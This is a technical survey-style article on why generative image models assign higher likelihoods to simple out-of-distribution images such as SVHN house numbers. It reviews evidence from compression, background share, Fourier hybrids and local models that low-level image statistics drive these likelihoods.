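# Low-level and high-level image features in out-of-distribution detection by generative models

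## Flagging unfamiliar images by their likelihood, and how it fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because neural networks often fail on such inputs without any outward sign. For example, a classifier for animal photographs will put a picture of a house number into one of its animal classes, sometimes with high confidence. One long-standing approach uses a generative model, which learns what the training images look like as a whole and needs no labels. The model assigns every possible image a likelihood, which is the probability density at that image, and images unlike the training data should receive a low one.

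With deep networks and photographs, that expectation often fails and is sometimes reversed. For example, a model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles. A leading explanation is that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features, which are properties that a program can compute from a few nearby pixels or in a few steps, such as smoothness, edges or local colour. High-level (or semantic) features, such as the kind of object in the picture, would then have little effect on the likelihood.

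### From a density to a detector

The idea of flagging unfamiliar inputs by their likelihood is older than deep learning. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of errors in trained networks, and tested a numerical measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites Bishop for the method that later work adopted, which is to fit a density model to the training inputs and make no prediction for inputs whose density is too low.

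One trains the model on a single dataset, then computes the log-likelihood of held-out images from that dataset to find the normal range of scores. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes using held-out data to choose a threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms. At a rate of 5%, the threshold is the log-likelihood that 5% of the held-out images score below, and any new image that scores below it counts as OOD.

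This method assumes that unfamiliar images receive low likelihoods, which is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed. A density must integrate to one over all possible images, so training that raises it in one place must lower it elsewhere. But nearly every possible arrangement of pixel values looks like television static, so a model can take density away from static and still leave plenty for photographs of every kind, including kinds absent from the training data.

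Four families of model supply the likelihoods.

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network *f* that turns an image *x* into a vector of the same size, which training pushes towards simple Gaussian noise. Invertibility makes the likelihood exact:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the density of the resulting noise vector, and the second corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. RealNVP and Glow are the most common flows in this literature.

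An *autoregressive model* such as PixelCNN or its successor PixelCNN++ goes through the pixels in a fixed order and predicts a probability for each value from the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the image's exact likelihood.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) pairs an encoder, which maps an image to a set of latent variables, with a decoder, which maps them back to an image. A hierarchical VAE stacks several layers of latent variables, with the lowest layer next to the pixels. The exact likelihood is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on it, and the same bound serves as the score (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021, *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*).

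A *diffusion model* is a network trained to remove noise. Training mixes each image with Gaussian noise at a random strength, and the network learns to predict the clean image or the noise. Applied step by step to pure noise, the network generates new images, and it can also be used to estimate an image's likelihood. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains a network to transform noise smoothly into images. Running that transformation backwards from any image gives the image's likelihood.

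Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a more likely image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, so its log-likelihood is −9,216 bits at 3 bits per dimension and −6,144 bits at 2. Lowering the score by one bit per dimension therefore makes the image 2 to the power 3,072 times as likely. For scale, a model that gave all 256 levels of every pixel value an equal chance would score exactly 8 bits per dimension.

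Most papers evaluate detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD image as more foreign than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution images score 3.1, 3.5 and 3.9 bits per dimension, and two OOD images score 2.4 and 3.6. Of the six possible pairs, the OOD image has the higher score in only two, both involving the one at 3.6, so the AUROC is 2/6, or 33%. Guessing gives 50%. An AUROC well below that means the detector tends to score in-distribution images as more foreign than OOD ones.

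### What the test images look like

The benchmark datasets are few and small, and the whole argument turns on their appearance.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as dogs, horses, trucks and boats. The object usually fills much of the frame, with grass, water or road around it, and colours often change a lot from one pixel to the next. CIFAR-100 has the same size and style but a hundred classes. Someone who saw only small patches would struggle to tell the two datasets apart.

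SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from Google Street View, also at 32 by 32 pixels. A typical image shows one or two digits against a wall or plate of a different colour, and is often slightly blurred. SVHN is smoother than CIFAR-10. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* by taking the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The differences centre on zero in both datasets, but cluster more tightly around it in SVHN.

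CelebA holds over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters usually shrink to 32 by 32 pixels to match the others. The last pair, FashionMNIST and MNIST, contains greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. FashionMNIST shows single items of clothing, shoes and bags on a black background, with folds and fabric in many shades of grey. MNIST shows handwritten digits in thin white strokes on a mostly empty black background.

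### House numbers score higher than the training images

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on some of these datasets and scored images from the others. Choi, Jang and Alemi reported the CIFAR-10/SVHN result at about the same time in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018). The table gives the averages from Nalisnick and colleagues.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
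| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (test images) | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | one uniform grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random pixels | 15.773 |
| SVHN | SVHN (test images) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (test images) | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST (test images) | 1.262 |

House numbers (SVHN) scored more than one bit per dimension better than unseen images from the model's own dataset. The histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards high likelihood, so a few odd images don't explain the result. The same happened with a model trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. A model trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied photo collection, gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet images, and modestly higher ones to both CIFAR sets.

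RealNVP, PixelCNN and a VAE all behaved the same way as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. SVHN images had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

Schirrmeister and colleagues measured an AUROC of 8.8% for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 12.6% for PixelCNN++. Flipping the sign of the score would be a poor remedy for such low values. Random pixels have by far the lowest likelihood in the table, so a flipped detector would rate them as the most normal images.

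More recent models still have this problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports 10.5% on the same pair with a flow-matching model, which means the model usually gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) tested a diffusion likelihood that scored 54.5%, which is close to chance.

The failure disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, and Schirrmeister and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.3%. But both models assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, so the same bias seems to explain both the success of the model trained on SVHN and the failure of the one trained on CIFAR-10.

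The sum of the two AUROCs gives a rough check on how much the training data affect the ranking. If the training data had no effect, the sum would be 100%, because every pair of images ranked correctly in one direction would be ranked incorrectly in the other. Two perfect detectors would give 200%. The sum here is 107.1%, and it is 108.5% for the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues on the same pair of datasets, so the training data shift the ranking only slightly.

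The table also supports this. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers, and one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no house numbers, needs 2.389. Training on the wrong data adds about a third of a bit per dimension. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the difference between CIFAR-10 images and house numbers is more than three times as large.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values. In their closing discussion, they added that the models seemed to capture "low-level statistics rather than high-level semantics", and much of the later work starts from that remark.

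### The low-level argument

Schirrmeister and colleagues turned the remark into an explicit set of hypotheses. In slightly simplified form the argument has three premises:

1. Natural images of all kinds share their low-level features.
2. Low-level features make up most of the likelihood.
3. The architecture of the models, and the way they are trained, favour low-level features over others.

Likelihood will therefore miss unfamiliar images that have the same local statistics as the training images and differ only in content. The part of the likelihood that depends on content is too small to reveal the difference.

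The shared features and their weight in the total are enough for that conclusion. The premise about architecture explains why this happens and suggests that a model with other tendencies might do better. Kirichenko and colleagues stated this premise most fully, under the name of inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and its training to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Any model short of a perfect optimum leaves some probability outside the training images. Countless densities reach the same training score while distributing that probability differently, so the training objective doesn't determine which one a model learns. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the architecture does, and that flows tend to learn solutions that rely on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which work for nearly any photograph.

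Results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fit this conclusion very well. The images in the two datasets differ mainly in their classes, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow separated them about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 51.7% when one dataset was treated as in-distribution and 49.2% when the other was.

The well-known SVHN case is different because its house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in smoothness, a low-level feature, as well as in content. If content were the only difference, the argument would predict an AUROC near 50%, not 8.8%. Explaining the reversed ranking requires a further claim, that the likelihood rises with smoothness whatever the training set was. Schirrmeister and colleagues make that claim, but it should be kept separate from the three premises because insensitivity to content and higher likelihood for smooth images are different faults, and fixing one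 may not fix the other.

### Four meanings of "low-level"

Much of the disagreement in this literature is hard to follow because "low-level" has at least four meanings, and authors slide between them.

"Low-level" can mean *local*. For Kirichenko and colleagues, low-level features are correlations between nearby pixels, for instance that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

"Low-level" can mean computable in few steps, as Schirrmeister and colleagues define it. They point out that in a convolutional network, whose layers each combine only neighbouring values, such features will also be local. In a network that connects every pixel to every unit, they need not be local. For example, the average brightness of the whole image takes a single sum.

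"Low-level" can mean *compressible*. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, measure an image's complexity by the number of bits a general compressor such as PNG needs to encode it. The paper does not explicitly call this a measure of low-level features, but Havtorn and colleagues interpret it that way, treating the compressor as a stand-in for a model of low-level features alone.

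"Low-level" can also mean *shared between datasets*. Havtorn and colleagues largely use the term this way when they argue that the lowest latent variables of a hierarchical VAE learn generic features that describe a wide range of data.

Most papers combine two or more of these. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), which concerns networks that output an unnormalised density, equates low-level features with local pixel correlations common to all natural images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) adds the position in the network, stating that early layers extract the low-level features, which generalise across data and represent local properties.

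For ordinary photographs the four mostly coincide, so treating them as interchangeable does little harm in many cases. But they don't always coincide. The grain of a particular camera sensor is local but not shared with pictures from other cameras. Static is entirely local but does not compress at all. A picture whose right half repeats its left half compresses well because of a regularity that spans the entire frame.

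The choice of meaning also changes the premises. If "low-level" means "shared", the first premise is true by definition and the argument depends entirely on the second. If it means "local", the first premise is an empirical claim, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN are a partial counterexample. Their local statistics overlap heavily but differ in smoothness, and a reversed ranking depends on that difference.

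The claim is also loose about which low-level features matter. Much of the evidence concerns smoothness, although the claim is often put in terms of textures and edges. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) contrasts "low-level texture" with "high-level semantics", and Havtorn and colleagues give edges as their example. Yet the uniform grey image, which has no texture or edges, has the highest likelihood in the table. When Bomatter and colleagues scored artificially damaged copies of CIFAR-10 images against clean ones, the AUROC was 100% for copies with added Gaussian noise but 20% for blurred copies, which means that the likelihood mostly ranked the blurred copies as more normal than the originals.

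Fine detail may well account for most of the bits in an image's score. But busy texture usually lowers the likelihood, because it makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, and an unfamiliar image gets a high likelihood mainly by having little such texture.

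## What raises and lowers an image's likelihood

Researchers can test whether likelihoods follow low-level features by looking for simple measurements that predict the likelihoods from a trained model, without building or retraining one. Some have compared likelihoods with existing properties of images, such as file size or the amount of plain background. Others have altered one property of an image and recorded how its likelihood changed. Results from both approaches suggest that likelihoods follow low-level features. But comparisons have trouble separating an image's low-level features from its content, and alterations tend to produce images unlike any photograph.

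### Compressed size

Serrà and colleagues scored twelve sets of images with Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10. Two sets were synthetic, one of random noise and one of single flat colours. Under PixelCNN++, the flat colours had the highest average likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, clothing, house numbers and photographs. The noise scored far below everything else. CIFAR-10, the training set, ranked sixth.

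That order looks like a progression from simple to complex. To measure complexity, Serrà and colleagues compressed each image losslessly and divided the file size in bits by the number of pixel values. The theoretical ideal would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image. No algorithm can compute that in general, but a compressor gives an upper bound.

The result is in bits per dimension, like a model's score, because any model that assigns probabilities can be used to build a compressor that encodes an image x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. Comparing likelihoods with PNG sizes therefore compares two compressors, and only the model's depends on the training images.

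PNG size and log-likelihood are closely related. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, where 1 or −1 is a perfect line and 0 is no linear relation. The correlation between PNG size and log-likelihood was −0.94 for Glow and −0.96 for PixelCNN++, and two other compressors gave −0.90 to −0.94. It was weaker for models trained on FashionMNIST, from −0.75 to −0.78. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a straight line accounts for, which is 92% for PixelCNN++, the strongest case, and about 60% for the FashionMNIST models.

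These figures pool all twelve sets, and the flat colours and noise greatly widen the range. Two measures that agree on such extremes will correlate strongly even if they disagree about ordinary photographs. A more demanding comparison uses each measure as a detector. The table gives AUROCs from Serrà and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. In one column, less likely images count as more foreign, and in the other, images with larger compressed files do.

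| Images compared with CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ likelihood | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 48.3% |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 64.2% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | 62.4% | 41.4% |
| Traffic signs | 59.9% | 35.7% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

Serrà and colleagues conclude that replacing the likelihoods with compressed sizes would give almost the same result. This is true for the simple datasets and the noise. On SVHN, a compressor that was never trained on CIFAR-10 makes practically the same mistake as the trained network. But traffic signs and celebrity faces mostly compress better than CIFAR-10 images, and PixelCNN++ still tends to give them lower likelihoods. So the model has learned something from its training set that file size doesn't capture, though the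 effect is small, and a detector based on likelihood does not do much better than chance on these images. Serrà and colleagues later built a detector from the difference between likelihood and compressed size.

### Plain backgrounds

For greyscale images, the share of pixels that are exactly zero is a cruder measure than file size but predicts likelihood nearly as well. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.85 between this share and an image's likelihood under PixelCNN++. In FashionMNIST and MNIST, the zero pixels are the black background. Maps of each pixel's contribution show that background pixels supply most of the likelihood and are the reason MNIST images score higher than FashionMNIST images.

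*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) examines how PixelCNN++ arrives at such scores. For each pixel, the model outputs a distribution with a centre and a width, and a narrow distribution centred near the pixel's actual value gives that value a high probability. The widths were markedly smaller on MNIST than on FashionMNIST, even though the model had trained on FashionMNIST. This is probably because a few preceding pixels are enough to predict that the next pixel in a black region will also be black.

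As an invented example, suppose a black pixel surrounded by black takes 0.1 bits to encode and any other pixel takes 5. A digit image that is 80% background then averages 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08 bits per dimension, while a clothing image that is 50% background averages 2.55. The digit would have a much higher likelihood even if strokes and fabric were equally hard to predict.

In some models the formula for the likelihood adds to the effect. An autoencoder encodes and decodes an image much as a VAE does, and its likelihood measures how well the reconstruction matches. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports correlations of 0.81 and 0.87 between the share of zeros and the log-likelihood for a common choice, the Bernoulli likelihood, and a continuous variant of it. The Bernoulli version scores a pixel of brightness x, between 0 and 1, as

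x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)

where p is the reconstructed brightness. The best possible p is x itself. A black pixel can then reach a score of 0, but a mid-grey pixel gets −0.69 even from a perfect reconstruction. Grey fabric therefore loses to black background whatever the network has learned. A Gaussian likelihood has the same maximum for every brightness, and with it the AUROC rose from below 50% to above 90%. PixelCNN++ and the flows don't use the Bernoulli formula, so this can't explain their results. But it does mean that a correlation with background may have different causes in different models.

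Colour photographs with plain backgrounds also tend to get higher likelihoods. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a random code into an image and trains against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. GANs don't compute likelihoods, so for generated images Krusinga and colleagues calculated a density from the probability of the code and how much the generator stretches the space around it, much as in a normalizing flow. They then trained another network to predict this density from the image alone, so that they could score real photographs.

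The CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihood had small objects against large, simple backgrounds, often plain blue. This was also true within single classes such as aeroplanes and cars, where images of large objects with a lot of fine detail had low likelihood.

Krusinga and colleagues' most telling result comes from MNIST. The digits with the highest likelihood were all 1s, which leave most of the image black. When they removed every 1 from the training set and trained again, the digits with the highest likelihood were still 1s.

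A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 also gave MNIST digits higher densities than nearly all CIFAR-10 images. This result is less certain because the network that predicts densities was trained only on images the GAN generated, so it had to extrapolate far beyond its training data for handwritten digits.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) uses a model that works roughly like a convolutional classifier in reverse, drawing an image from coarse to fine. Its likelihood has one term for reconstruction error and another for the latent variables, and the reconstruction term dominates. When Huang and colleagues compared the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihoods to the 25 with the lowest, they found dull backgrounds in the first group and high contrast in the second. They suggest that images are easy to reconstruct when their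 pixels vary little and stay close to the average image.

Fifty images judged by eye are weak evidence, but the observation is still useful because it concerns contrast, which is different from smoothness. A fine checkerboard in two nearly identical greys, for example, has low contrast but isn't smooth. In photographs, low contrast and smoothness usually occur together, so we can't tell from correlations like the ones above which of them a model responds to.

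### A likelihood rebuilt from neighbouring pixels

File size and background are indirect measures of low-level structure. Schirrmeister and colleagues tried to rebuild the likelihood from local information alone, then checked how closely the result matched Glow's likelihoods.

They began with the differences that had shown SVHN to be smoother than CIFAR-10, between each pixel and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They sorted these into a histogram with 100 equally wide bins, which gives the probability density of a difference of any size. To score an image, they looked up the density h for every pixel and summed the logarithms:

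score(x) = Σᵢ log h(xᵢ − average of the neighbourhood of i)

They call this a pseudo-likelihood. Each pixel's probability depends on neighbours whose probabilities depend on that pixel, so the product doesn't define a proper density over images. The pseudo-likelihood contains no information about anything larger than a 3 × 3 square of pixels.

Schirrmeister and colleagues compared the scores by Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed order. The pseudo-likelihoods correlated above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods, whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection. A histogram of a hundred numbers can thus put images in nearly the same order as a deep network does. However, the images came from both SVHN and CIFAR-10, so some of the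 agreement may only reflect that both scores rank the smoother dataset higher.

A second test used a more powerful local model. Schirrmeister and colleagues cut each image into 16 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, trained a small Glow to score each patch independently, and added up the patch scores to score the image. This model can learn what an edge or a bit of fur looks like, and perhaps even a wheel, but it has no information about how the patches fit together. Its likelihoods correlated above 0.95 with those of the full Glow.

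The result shows that larger structure has little effect on which images get higher likelihoods, and a detector depends on that ranking. Larger structure could still contribute to the full model. If knowledge of how patches fit together saved about the same number of bits on every image, the ranking would stay the same.

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained full Glow models separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, and the likelihoods from any two of these models correlated above 0.96. A model trained only on house numbers (SVHN) therefore ranked images in nearly the same order as one trained only on animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The correlation between models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST was lower, at 0.85.

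The average scores point the same way for CIFAR, though less so for house numbers.

| Images scored | Glow trained on the same dataset | Glow trained on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.40 bits per dimension | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| SVHN | 2.07 | 2.34 |

Both CIFAR sets are subsets of Tiny Images, but Schirrmeister and colleagues found that removing the CIFAR images from Tiny Images made no substantial difference.

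For CIFAR-10, training on the right dataset saves about 0.01 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 pixel values, that is roughly 30 bits out of more than 10,000, though rounding in the table makes the estimate imprecise. Thirty bits make an image about a billion times as likely, which seems like enough evidence for a detector, but they barely affect the ranking because differences in smoothness and detail between images can amount to thousands of bits. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore compatible with a model that has learned a good deal about its own dataset, but a detector would need to isolate that part of the score to use it.

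### Ranking images within one dataset

Images from different datasets differ in content as well as in smoothness, which weakens every comparison between datasets. This problem mostly goes away within a single dataset, because every image comes from the same source as the training data. In CIFAR-10, the plainer photographs get higher likelihoods than the busier ones, and there would be no obvious reason for this if content decided the likelihood.

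Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under an unusually wide range of models. For PixelCNN++, iGPT, Glow, a diffusion model and I-JEPA, the highest-density images were smooth and clean, and the lowest-density images were busy and textured.

iGPT applies a language-model architecture to images and, like PixelCNN++, predicts pixels in order. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, not on CIFAR-10. I-JEPA turns an image into a list of features for use in other tasks. It isn't a generative model, and it wasn't trained to output a likelihood.

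To get a density from I-JEPA, Lu and colleagues adapted the likelihood calculation used in normalizing flows. They computed the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and summed the logarithms of its nonzero singular values, which measures how strongly the network stretches the space around an image. They then added the density of the features under a simple reference distribution such as a Gaussian. This gives the exact likelihood in a flow, but in a feature extractor it gives a score that behaves only somewhat like a likelihood and may not integrate to one over all images.

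Lu and colleagues compared the rankings with two measures of simplicity. One was the size of the image as a JPEG file, with the sign flipped so that simpler images score higher. The other was based on the average difference between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels in a greyscale copy, again with the sign flipped. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Model | JPEG simplicity | Simplicity by pixel differences |
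|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

All the correlations are positive, and none is small. Since none of these images is out-of-distribution, the preference for simple images can't be explained by how models respond to out-of-distribution data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and the work that followed it had mostly described differences between datasets. Lu and colleagues treat the reversed SVHN ranking as one case of a much more general ordering of images by likelihood.

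However, the two columns differ for PixelCNN++, where JPEG size accounts for most of the ranking and differences between adjacent pixels account for much less. The second measure ignores colour, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap also suggests that "smoothness" in the narrow sense is too simple a description. Regular stripes have large differences between adjacent pixels and can still be easy to predict, so compressibility is probably a better summary of what PixelCNN++ responds to.

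The models also rank images similarly. The rankings of the diffusion model and PixelCNN++ correlated at 0.89, although the two have different architectures and were trained on different images. iGPT's ranking correlated at 0.75 with each of theirs. I-JEPA's correlations were lower, at 0.46 with the diffusion model and 0.49 with iGPT. Lu and colleagues got a similar ranking even when they retrained several of the models on only the most complex images.

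DINOv2, another feature extractor, was an exception. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 images barely correlated with those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (−0.07 to −0.02), and correlated moderately with I-JEPA's (0.42). DINOv2 was trained on much larger images, so Lu and colleagues had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images before scoring them. They think this heavy enlargement, combined with DINOv2's inductive bias, disturbed the ranking.

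They checked this on ImageNet photographs of eagles, which are closer to the size that DINOv2 expects. This time DINOv2's ranking was similar to those of the other models. The rankings of DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57, and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66. This supports the explanation but doesn't quite settle it. I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged CIFAR-10 images and still ranked them from simple to complex, so something about the DINOv2 network itself must contribute to the difference.

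Aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 often appear against clear sky, so plain images could in principle rank higher because they show aeroplanes. This can't explain the ranking of the eagle photographs, since they all show eagles.

*Rectified flow* is a form of flow matching that learns nearly straight paths from noise to images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports that rectified flow likelihoods, like those of some other generative models, depend on the complexity of held-out images. Methods that use likelihoods to guess whether an image was in a model's training set could therefore mistake a simple image for a training image merely because it is simple.

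### Simplifying images step by step

Even a strong correlation between complexity and likelihood could arise because complexity accompanies something else that affects the likelihood. Changing an image's complexity and computing its likelihood again tests directly whether complexity itself has an effect.

Serrà and colleagues divided images of random noise into square blocks and replaced each block with its average colour. The blocks ranged from 1 pixel wide, which leaves the image unchanged, through 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels to 32, which turns the whole image into one flat colour. The likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose with each increase in block size, and PixelCNN++ behaved similarly. None of these images depicts anything, so their content can't explain the rise.

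Averaging over larger blocks makes the mosaics smoother, but it also makes them much greyer, because it pulls the values towards the middle of the range. Random values between 0 and 255 have a standard deviation of about 74. The average of the 16 values in a 4 × 4 block has a standard deviation of about 18, and the average of a whole 32 × 32 image has one of about 2.

Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that contrast alone affects the likelihood. When they moved the pixel values of real images closer to the middle value of 128, the likelihoods rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although the content of the images stayed the same. But this change doesn't isolate the effect of contrast either, because halving an image's contrast also halves every difference between neighbouring pixels. The two experiments suggest that likelihood rises as pixels become easier to predict, and that both blurring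 and reducing contrast make them easier to predict.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, extended the test to photographs. They both lowered and raised the complexity of 1,024 test images from CIFAR-10. To lower it, they averaged each image in blocks, as Serrà and colleagues had done. To raise it, they added weak noise to between 1 and 32 randomly placed patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which together cover at most half of the image.

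This design improves on pure noise because a photograph with a few faint specks still shows the same thing, so the change in score has little to do with content. Weak noise in small patches also barely alters the overall contrast. Content is harder to rule out at the other end of the series, where a photograph averaged in blocks of 16 pixels consists of four coloured squares and no longer shows anything.

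Osada and colleagues tested five flow architectures on both these photographs and averaged noise images. They focused on the first term of a flow's likelihood, the density of the noise vector to which the network maps the image. This density rose as the images became simpler in all ten combinations of architecture and image type. In the three architectures where the second term, for stretching, can vary between images, it rose too, so the two terms did not cancel each other. PixelCNN++, which has no such terms, responded to complexity in much the same way.

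The effect doesn't need large changes. Lu and colleagues found that very faint noise was enough to remove SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 under Glow.

### Exchanging amplitude and phase

Blurring or fading an image changes its low-level statistics but keeps its content. Schirrmeister and colleagues used the Fourier transform to combine the low-level statistics of one image with the layout of another.

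The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern is a set of soft parallel stripes that cover the whole frame, with a particular width and direction. Broad stripes produce gradual changes in brightness and narrow ones produce fine detail. Two numbers describe the part that each pattern plays:

- The *amplitude* is the strength of the stripes. A smooth image has strong broad stripes and very weak narrow ones, and a busy image has stronger narrow ones.
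- The *phase* is the position of the stripes, or how far they shift sideways. An edge appears where the bright and dark bands of many patterns line up at the same place.

Amplitudes therefore record how much fine and coarse variation an image contains, and phases record where it goes. For a pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, the transform is

F(u, v) = A(u, v) · e^(iφ(u, v))

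where A is the amplitude and φ the phase. To make a hybrid, Schirrmeister and colleagues took A from one image and φ from another, and reversed the transform to get back to pixels.

An image's Fourier amplitudes determine the average correlation between its pixels at every distance and direction, if opposite edges of the frame are treated as joined. A hybrid made from the amplitudes of one image and the phases of another therefore inherits its contrast and pixel correlations from the first, but looks much more like the second to a human viewer. If the amplitudes came from a house number and the phases from a horse, a viewer would probably recognise the horse.

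Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, using images from SVHN and CIFAR-10, and scored the hybrids with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The hybrids' likelihoods correlated strongly with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes (Spearman correlation above 0.8) but hardly at all with those of the images that supplied the phases (below 0.05), even though a hybrid looks like the image that supplied its phases.

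This is the most direct evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on content, because the experiment separates content from pixel correlations, which normally go together. It is slightly less direct evidence for local features. Amplitudes cover the broadest stripes as well as the narrowest, so they include the correlation between pixels on opposite sides of the frame. The result therefore fits any account in which pixel correlations drive the likelihood, whatever their range. The 8 × 8 patches are better evidence that short-range correlations are enough.

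The hybrids also differ from real photographs, because combining one image's amplitudes with another's phases leaves ripples and ghostly traces across the frame. No model in these experiments was trained on similar images, so the models may behave differently on hybrids than on real photographs. Rank correlations can hide such a difference because they ignore the overall level of the scores. If every hybrid scored far below both of its source images, the correlations could be exactly the same, even though Glow would be responding strongly to the mismatch between amplitude and phase.

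## Experiments that change the model, its training data or its input

If an image's likelihood depends mostly on low-level features, a model limited to those features should give images almost the same scores as a full model. Making those features harder to use should change the scores and might improve detection. Researchers have tested both predictions by redesigning the models. They have also changed the data the models learn from by choosing unusual sets of images, adding class labels, or replacing pixels with features from another network.

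### A model limited to nearby pixels

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) compared an ordinary PixelCNN with a local version. In the ordinary model, many layers combine neighbouring positions. Information spreads further with each of these layers, so a prediction can draw on a large part of the image. In the local version, only the first layer combines positions. With a window of 7 × 7 pixels, the prediction for each pixel depends on 24 others, in three rows of seven above it and three pixels to its left.

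The table gives their results in bits per dimension. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST.

| Trained on | Images scored | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
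| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

The full and local models score almost the same on unfamiliar images. The full model has a clear advantage only on images from its own dataset, and even there it is small. A CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, takes about 9,600 bits under the full model and 10,000 under the local one, so everything the full model has learned about larger structure reduces the total by about 400 bits. Images of house numbers take about 6,500 bits under either model, which is roughly 3,400 fewer than CIFAR-10 images under the local model and 3,000 fewer under the full one.

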